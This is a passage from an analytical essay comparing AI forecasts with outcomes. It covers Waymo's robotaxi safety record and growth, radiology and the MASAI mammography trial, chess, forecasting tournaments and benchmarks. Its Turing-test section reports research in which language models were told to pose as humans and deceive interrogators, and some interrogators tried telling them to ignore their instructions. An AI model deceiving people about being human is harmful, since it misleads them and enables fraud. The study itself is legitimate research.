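The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so *F* is 0.0000000109 per mile and *n* is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google had 55 cars at the time, and they had covered 1.3 million miles. Drivers with the average human record would have caused about 0.014 deaths over that distance, so the absence of deaths was almost no evidence about the cars' rate of fatal crashes.

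That calculation assumes a perfect record. Allowing for some deaths, the same method gives much longer distances:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a death rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Measuring the death rate itself takes far more driving. To know it to within 20%, a researcher needs to observe about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Safer cars would need to drive even further, because deaths would be less frequent.

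Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could show its cars were safe by test-driving alone before it let the public ride. They were right, and nobody waited for such a demonstration. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about four million miles without an injury would show an injury rate below the human average. A company could therefore start with a small service, collect evidence on minor crashes, and learn about serious ones as the service grew.

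### What Waymo's safety record shows

Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough to report to the police in its first million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's cars now drive about four million miles every week. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports a total of more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, and three months later the total was 271.3 million.

By Waymo's count, its cars were in about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death over that distance, 95% fewer than the 58 expected of average human drivers on the same streets. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less frequent. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

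Waymo's total is very close to 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of another Waymo, and a second car then struck and killed the rider. If these two deaths are counted regardless of fault, Waymo would need at least 578 million miles. At 50 million miles a quarter, it would get there around the start of 2028. The national death rate is also a poor standard for city streets, since it includes rural roads and motorways. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

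Waymo produced these figures, which is a reason for caution. But it used crash reports that US law requires, and it publishes the data so others can repeat the analysis. Its researchers also published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. In their 2025 paper, which covered 56.7 million miles, they found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

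The choice of comparison matters more. The average for human drivers includes drunk and exhausted people, and many old cars. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, accounts for the age of the cars by comparing Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those for cars built from 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims. Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers is harder because nobody has a good figure for how many miles they drive. Waymo's figures also leave out freeways, where it has driven relatively little.

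### Remote staff, sensors, permits and depots

A Waymo car that cannot interpret a situation can ask a person in an office for information, but the software still does the driving. The best recent figures on how often this happens come from the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides in the state. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars there stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times between July and September, or about four times per 100 rides and once every 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so at present a fleet that drives twice as far needs about twice as much help.

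The equipment was once far too expensive for a taxi. The spinning laser scanner on Google's early cars cost about $75,000. Waymo said in 2017 that making its own scanners had cut the cost by 90%. Its newest system has 13 cameras, down from 29 in the previous one.

Driverless car companies have to get permission separately in each place they operate. In California, a company needs approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run cars without drivers and from the utilities commission to charge passengers. In August 2026 the commission approved Waymo's expansion across 18 counties, while the company's earlier filing had covered five. Hubbard treats the larger area as a statement of intent, because the public data do not show where people took rides.

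Somebody also has to clean, charge and repair the cars, and fetch them when they get stuck. Taxi drivers do much of this themselves, so a company that removes the driver has to staff several smaller jobs. Stumpf notes in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that Waymo will need more remote operators as well as more vehicles.

A fleet whose cars all run the same software can also lose access to a type of road all at once. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and began returning to them at the end of July. Rides in California averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, down from 315,000 in June. The pause may explain the fall, but the data are not enough to confirm it.

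### From 50,000 rides a week to half a million

Waymo's growth since 2023 has been quick:

| Date | Paid rides per week |
|---|---:|
| May 2023 | 10,000 |
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | over 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |

eWeek looked at the first two years of this growth and suggested that Waymo would probably reach a million rides a week by early 2026 if it continued. The arithmetic was sound, since rides had been doubling about every five months. But after growing fivefold in the eleven months to April 2025, they only doubled in the next eleven. Waymo was adding slightly more rides than before, from a much larger base.

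The company aims to provide a million rides a week by the end of 2026. Rides in California reached a record 1,528,823 in September, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the weekly peak in April.

There is no equally good count for the whole country. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, cites city-by-city fleet figures from Bloomberg that put just over half of Waymo's cars in California. If cars elsewhere were equally busy, Waymo would have provided about 650,000 rides a week in September. The true figure is probably lower, because many of the other cities are new. Herger's estimate of four million rides a month is much higher, but it starts from 1.4 million a month in the San Francisco area alone, which is more than the whole state averaged in July and August. Waymo will probably miss its target, because it would have to grow by more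 than half in three months to meet it.

Waymo's fleet is growing faster than its number of rides. In October, Dimauro (2026) reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that the company planned to go from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027. The plan includes reaching 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Ramirez in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*. Both reports rest on unnamed sources. If Waymo reaches 20,000, it will have about as many cars as it was planning for in 2018.

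The additional cars in California have mostly been driving empty. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in the state between July and September, 18% more than in the previous quarter, while the number of rides fell by 3%. The cars had no passenger for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1%. The average ride covered 4.25 miles and required 8.2 miles of driving.

Any taxi has to drive some miles empty. Fehr & Peers, a consultancy working for Uber and Lyft, estimated in 2019 that the two companies' cars had no passenger for 38% to 46% of their miles in six American metropolitan areas. Waymo's share is only a little higher than that of these human competitors, but it has been rising. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand over the summer, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that the freeway pause may have left them badly distributed. Only excess supply would be a lasting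 worry, and figures for the next few quarters should help show whether that is the cause.

Waymo does not publish its own accounts, but *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) gives results for Other Bets, the Alphabet division that contains Waymo and some smaller businesses. Other Bets lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier. These figures cannot show whether a mature driverless service is profitable, because a company expanding into new cities would lose money even if its established ones were profitable. Investors seem to expect a mature service to be profitable, since they put $16 billion of equity into Waymo in February and lent it another $5 billion in October.

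### Were the sceptics right?

Companies developing driverless cars had much better access to the technology than the roboticist Rodney Brooks, but his dates were clearly more accurate. In January 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service before 2021, even one with fixed stops and restrictions on weather and hours. He did not expect a broader service in ten such cities before 2025. Both predictions held, while the companies' dates were years too early. The companies were also raising money and recruiting engineers, and predicting a later date would not have helped them do either.

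Waymo's record is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim, made by some sceptics, that a car could not cope with city traffic until it had something close to human understanding. Its cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter, in places including San Francisco and Los Angeles, with far fewer injuries than human drivers. They need human help every 200 miles, which is a fair objection, but most of those calls do not involve an emergency that only a person could resolve, because the crash figures would then be much worse.

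Many optimists were wrong about the product as well as the timing. They expected people to buy cars that could drive almost anywhere, but passengers have instead got a taxi service with a defined area, a depot and support staff. The service is still tiny. Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, about 15,000 times as far as Waymo's cars do at their present rate.

Waymo is now growing fast for a business that has to buy cars and win permits, but its plans depend on even faster growth. If rides across the country grew by 50% a year, as they did in California in the year to September, Waymo would provide roughly a million a week at the end of 2027. With 20,000 cars, that would be about eight rides per car per day, compared with about 24 in California now. Unless demand grows faster as Waymo opens more cities, the company will have to buy fewer cars than planned.

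New cities will also test the software in different conditions. Waymo's safety figures come from places that get hardly any snow. In September 2026, it began opening its service to the public in Denver, which gets plenty of snow (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

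## Radiology: good image readers and continued demand for radiologists

In October 2016, while car companies were promising driverless cars by about 2020, Geoffrey Hinton made a similar forecast about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Hinton is a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies much of today's AI and later won him a Nobel Prize. At a Toronto conference run by the Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-ups, he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet, and said people should stop training them. According to MRIquestions, a teaching site on medical imaging, he said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten.

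Even the later date has now passed, and the United States has more radiologists than it did in 2016. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, remembers that nobody on stage objected. He distinguishes between Hinton's prediction that software would take over the diagnostic task and Hinton's advice about training. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on how hospitals work and what else radiologists do.

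Hinton has since said much the same. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In a June 2026 interview quoted by the political opinion site Townhall in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he said that cheaper reading had led to more scans, not fewer radiologists. He also admitted that he had based his view of the whole profession on one former student, who didn't particularly like people and spent his working life interpreting scans.

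### Ten years of hiring

An economist interviewed in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. In May 2026 a recruiting site counted 7,469 vacancies, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, 9% more than the year before. Gans cites a different estimate of $520,000, up 48% since 2015. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over that decade, so most of the 48% rise was inflation.

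The radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has grown by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. American hospitals have also kept adding radiology training places, according to figures from AuntMinnie (2026).

| Year | Diagnostic places offered | Filled | Interventional places offered | Filled |
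|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 1,129 | 1,128 | 168 | 168 |
| 2023 | 1,149 | 1,149 | 176 | 174 |
| 2024 | 1,162 | 1,158 | 188 | 185 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 1,189 | 202 | 199 |
| 2026 | 1,239 | 1,214 | 238 | 228 |

Tonie Reincke, an interventional radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that talk of AI replacing radiologists might discourage medical students from entering the field. The number of unfilled training places has risen slightly, but 1,741 people applied for the 1,083 second-year diagnostic places in 2026. Training takes five or six years. A doctor who started in 2016 despite Hinton's prediction would have qualified at about the first date he gave, and would have had little trouble finding work.

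Demand for radiologists has continued even though AI has entered the field. *This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that 1,041 of the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration were for radiology. It also cites the official forecast that employment in radiology will grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

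### Reading scans is about a third of the work

A thousand approved devices cover less of a radiologist's work than one might expect. According to an analysis by the writer Deena Mousa, which Gans draws on, most of these models detect one finding in one type of image, such as nodules in lung CT scans. To cover even a modest part of a day's cases, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models and know which question to ask each one. A model can also be less accurate at a hospital whose scanners and patients differ from those in its training data.

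According to Mousa, diagnosis takes only about a third of a radiologist's time. Radiologists also supervise examinations, decide how to carry out scans, discuss results with other doctors and teach. If software did all the diagnosis instantly, the speed-up under Amdahl's law would be 1 / (1 − 1/3), or 1.5 times. A department of 30 radiologists could then do its existing work with 20.

People who cite radiology as reassuring often skip this step. Christoph Herpfer, the economist in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, argues that a job won't disappear until AI can do all of its tasks, because people spend the time they save on the others. He may be right, but the job could still employ many fewer people. The department of 30 would need 50% more scans to keep everyone employed. American radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If diagnosis were fully automated and the other work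 grew in proportion to caseloads, that increase would keep only 25 of the 30 employed.

Actual time savings have been much smaller. Jeff Chang, a former radiologist, co-founded a company whose software drafts the conclusions of radiology reports, and he says the software saves a radiologist close to an hour per shift. When caseloads are growing, radiologists can easily fill that time by reading more scans.

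It is less clear how much of the growth AI caused. Hinton's explanation is plausible, and cheap yarn had a similar effect on the demand for weavers. But Americans were also getting older and more of them had health insurance, so hospitals would probably have done more scans anyway. Some of the extra work may not be useful. In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, the Spanish radiologist Álvaro Palazón says that software often mistakes a nipple on a chest X-ray for a possible tumour. He thinks AI currently makes more work than it saves and may lead to unnecessary tests for patients.

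More scans also require more people to operate the scanners. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 radiologic technologists, roughly 600 fewer than would be normal for a labour market of its size. Both authors run training programmes for health workers, so they have an interest in the shortage, but the figure comes from a labour-market data company. If reading scans became very cheap, the supply of technologists could limit the number of scans.

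Payment rules would keep a doctor involved even if the software were excellent. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It is also unclear who would be responsible if software missed a cancer. Mousa adds that insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because the same software fault could harm many more patients than one careless doctor could. European law treats diagnostic AI as high-risk and requires effective human oversight.

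### MASAI: fewer readings and more cancers found

Software has done much better in breast screening. Sweden's screening programme normally has two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that needed only one reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites in south-west Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual two readers. The software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check.

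*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the cancers that screening missed. The number of false alarms below is the number of recalls minus the number of cancers found.

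| Result | With AI | Two readers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

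With the software, radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened, made 44% fewer readings and raised almost the same number of false alarms. The drop in readings was most of what this method could achieve, since at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, which limited the reduction to about 52%. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found a smaller improvement in detection, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

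The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. A method that saved time by overlooking dangerous tumours would produce more of them. The AI group had 12% fewer, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had set out to show only that AI-supported screening would not raise the rate by more than 20%. They narrowly succeeded, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

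The rise in sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught, needs careful interpretation. The published rates work out at about 82 interval cancers, those that appeared after screening, in the AI group and 93 in the other. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Even the favourable end of the confidence interval would give only about 33 fewer. Most of the extra cancers therefore would probably not have come to light during follow-up if screening had missed them. Some were probably dangerous tumours that doctors could treat early. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily.

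The trial was too short to show how many there were of each, but Hernström and colleagues report encouraging details. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. About half of the additional non-invasive ones were high-grade, the kind more likely to become dangerous.

Breast screening suited the software unusually well. Radiologists ask the same question about every image, and the images are fairly standard. The programme was already paying for a second reader, so the clinics could save a great deal of work without reorganising the way factories had to for electric motors. A radiologist was still responsible for every result. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads a screening mammogram, the same arrangement would save no readings.

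Fewer readings need not mean fewer radiologists in Europe either. Germany also uses two readers, and many programmes are short of radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Guidelines have recently recommended screening women in their forties and early seventies as well, so programmes could spend much of the time they save examining more women.

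### Old software in new trials

MASAI enrolled its first participants in April 2021, and Gommers and colleagues published the main result in January 2026. Researchers spent at least two of those years waiting to see which women developed cancer, and better software would not have shortened the wait. René Vidal, an engineering and radiology professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Eadicicco that an AI tool might take around eight years to develop, test clinically and get approved. Mousa also says that a company needs new approval if it retrains an approved model.

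The best clinical evidence usually describes old software. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1. Version 2.1 gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. But both versions gave the highest score to about 45% of interval cancers. Several other systems have reached a similar overall accuracy, and the paper suggests that software working alone may be close to a plateau. If so, further gains may have to come from combining software and radiologists more effectively.

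That is difficult because radiologists and the software make different mistakes. Nina Kottler, a radiology executive interviewed by Knowable Magazine, asks how to ensure that a radiologist accepts the software's answer whenever it is right and rejects it whenever it is wrong. Radiologists would add nothing if they always agreed with the software, but they would save no time if they checked everything from scratch.

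Hinton's ten-year timeline was reasonable for mammograms. In a Swedish study that AuntMinnie covered in 2023, AI alone did about as well as two radiologists. Fredrik Strand, one of the researchers, said AI could now replace some radiologist readings in breast screening. Inaccurate software is therefore not the only reason some clinics still have a person read every mammogram.

General-purpose AI models could remove a different obstacle, the need for a separate tool for each finding, because they accept any image and any question. Their accuracy was still poor in September 2025, when *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested five of them on 50 deliberately difficult cases. Qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees got 45%, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, got 30%. Scores on such hard cases are weak evidence of how well the models would do routine work, and newer models may well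 have overtaken the trainees. But a hospital would need to see a model do well on thousands of ordinary scans, including many with nothing wrong, before letting it read them alone.

AI may also change who reads a scan before it removes the need for a reader. Palazón says that Spanish emergency doctors already use AI on chest and bone X-rays because there are too few radiologists, and that the doctors' readings have improved. He thinks the software reads these images about as well as a general radiologist but worse than a specialist.

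Gans argues that if AI has not harmed radiologists, who seemed so exposed, workers elsewhere can be more confident about their own jobs. But handloom weavers also had decades of growth before manufacturers had a good power loom, and radiologists have not yet faced software that is both broad and accurate. Radiologists also have protections that many other workers lack. Copywriters and computer programmers, for example, usually need no licence, and customers can buy such work even if no person has checked it.

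## Chess, conversation and mathematics: AI tests passed without the expected effects

A hospital can usually trust a doctor who has passed a difficult radiology exam to read ordinary scans, but it can't assume the same of software with the same score. Tests for people rely on abilities that the examiner never checks. A British driving examiner needs only about 40 minutes on the road with a learner because almost any learner can already recognise a child, follow a police officer's signal and guess that somebody may run after a ball that rolls into the street. Millions of people have also passed the same test and then driven for decades. A new machine doesn't have that background knowledge or a comparable track record.

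Psychologists have known for over a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. This may not hold for a machine that works differently from a person. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any accountant but can do nothing else an accountant does. Nobody expects a calculator to have an accountant's other skills, but researchers have wrongly expected machines that could pass harder tests to have the other abilities of people who pass them.

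### Chess and Moravec's paradox

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, forecast that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. They also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem in that time. Chess seemed a good test because the only strong players were people, who could also think about other things. Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

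IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997, 29 years after Simon and Newell's deadline. It examined about 200 million positions a second on purpose-built chips and scored them by rules that its engineers had refined with the help of grandmasters. None of this was much use for holding a conversation or recognising a face. Second Thoughts points out that people recognised only in hindsight that computer chess did not mean general intelligence was close. There had been plenty of warning by 1997, since chess programs had improved for decades without becoming better at anything else. Simon and Newell had misjudged what such a machine would show, as well as how long it would take to build.

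In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described a wider pattern, now called Moravec's paradox. Computers could match adults fairly easily on intelligence tests or at draughts, but giving them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving was difficult or impossible. Moravec's explanation was that evolution has refined sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both superbly without noticing any effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to automate.

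In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) uses the paradox to predict which jobs AI will learn first. He expects AI to reach human level soonest at tasks where data is plentiful and evolution has not finely tuned human ability. By this reasoning, scientific work is more exposed than it looks, although an influential 2023 study of chatbots and jobs treated scientific skills as a protection. The paradox concerns the order in which machines learn things and is little help in predicting dates. It also does not mean that perception will stay out of reach, since software now reads mammograms and drives taxis.

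### A machine that passes by seeming less clever

Alan Turing proposed a much broader test in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The interrogator can bring up any subject, so the machine's designers can't prepare it for just one. Turing guessed that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

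Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this test in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four of them as the interrogator. In each round, the interrogator chatted side by side with another participant and an AI system for up to five minutes. The systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. All the language models received some background information and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some rounds, GPT-4.5 and Llama were also told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

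Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI system as the human. A system that interrogators couldn't tell from a person would score 50%.

| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Online participants, 5 minutes | Online participants, 15 minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
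| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |

With its persona, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games overall, so interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. Without the persona it won 36%, which still meets Turing's forecast that interrogators would be wrong at least 30% of the time. With the undergraduates alone, the version without the persona would have fallen short of that threshold.

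The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs of a human, so a model had to leave most of its vast knowledge out of its answers to win. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness, or more precisely how well a contestant matches the interrogator's idea of a human. The researchers had to tell the models which persona to adopt. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that would take.

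The persona is a weak reason to dismiss the result because, as Jones and Bergen say, every program needs instructions, and a few lines about slang do not supply 15 minutes of conversation. A better objection is that the interrogators were amateurs with no particular incentive to get the answer right. The most accurate ones typed nonsense or tried tricks such as telling the contestant to ignore its instructions. A practised interrogator with an hour might still catch any of these models. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) used 72,191 tests to compare 37 AI systems with people on six tasks, including conversation, word association and captioning pictures. They also describe the gap between AI and people as narrowing.

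Philosophers had argued for decades about what a pass would prove, and the pass settled very little. By then, many people were already using language models at work, and whether the models could pose as human didn't matter for most of that use, though it does matter for fraud. Jones told the university that for the models the test is "a game about lying", and that people should be less confident that a stranger online is a person.

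### What forecasters expected in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how surprising recent progress was. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it ran from June to October 2022, had 169 participants, and rewarded accuracy. Some participants were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, and others were experts on particular risks. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers.

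Superforecasters and domain experts were asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups had also underestimated scores on three benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across the four outcomes, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

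Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite mistake about clean energy, overestimating progress. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 320,000 tonnes a year, and experts expected 600,000, but the real figure was about 10,000.

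The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on both clean technologies. Each field had its own experts, and in each they expected more progress than the superforecasters did. That helped their accuracy where progress was fast and hurt it where progress was slow, so overall the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public.

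Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts and perhaps slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but it did not beat continuing the trend. The questions happened to favor these rules somewhat, since many concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Forecasters who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than those who did badly.

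Trend lines succeeded in the tournament, consistent with the record for solar panels, but they require past progress to extrapolate from. Erdil thinks extrapolation works for tasks that AI already does passably, but fails for those it can't do at all. In 2013, economists assumed that computers would do only what programmers could specify step by step. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and could not do that left out answering questions, generating images, programming and mathematics. Anyone who forecast only improvements to the AI in that table would have missed most of what followed.

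Erdil instead asks what a task requires. The human brain shows that a certain amount of computing power and training data is enough, and AI developers already have both for most tasks. They lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil estimates that finding one may take a total amount of computation anywhere from roughly what they have already used to 10^45 operations, which is at least a quadrillion times more. This is a sound reason not to rule milestones out, but the range is too wide to predict much about when AI will reach them.

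### Accurate about scores, less accurate about effects

People who follow AI closely have done better over short periods. A newsletter, the AI Digest, asked 421 people to predict a set of figures for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, helped to review the results:

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems (expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
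| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple office tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

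These forecasters were not typical, since half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were forecasting only a year ahead, and some had seen new results that raised the starting scores. Even so, they predicted a twentyfold rise in FrontierMath scores almost exactly. People who expected human-level machines after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them sooner, so people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about what those scores mean.

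The forecasters were less accurate about the world outside the tests. Public concern barely rose, as a sceptic might have expected, but revenue was nearly twice the forecast. Part of that gap came from an outdated starting figure. Even from the better estimate of $6.4 billion, revenue grew 4.8 times in a year, when many respondents had assumed two or three. Revenue measures what customers will pay, not how much more they produce, but it is still an effect, and it came faster than even these forecasters predicted. The effects that follow a passed test can therefore be larger than people expected as well as smaller.

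### Tests that last about a year

In July 2025 Epoch AI released Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI system, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning it could no longer separate good models from better ones. The two scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original 50 in Tier 4 with a corrected 43. Those errors can't account for much of the rise from 5% to 97.6%.

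Another benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives two scores from the same day in September. Astra got 62.7% with the foundation's standard test software, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The lower score is the fair one for comparing models, but a customer who can use OpenAI's features may care more about the higher one. A forecast that AI would "solve ARC-AGI-3 in 2026" could be right or wrong depending on which software the forecaster meant.

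The research organisation METR took a different approach, partly because a test can't show further progress once a model scores 100%. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, METR puts the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. It considers measurements above that unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. The scale has no upper limit, but someone still has to write the tasks and pay skilled people to do them for comparison.

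Errors in a test can also make a good forecast look bad. The forecasters in the AI Digest survey expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the best model got 80.9%. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the test's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. A program that solved all 500 could therefore have scored as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in models' training data, which would have raised scores.

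### "Weakly general AI": four tests in one milestone

A forecaster can try to avoid the weakness of any single test by combining several. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, requires a single AI system to pass four tests. The system must also be able to explain its answers, a condition meant to exclude a bundle of separate programs.

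| Criterion | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Disputed |
| Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Probably met |
| Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score met, training condition doubtful |
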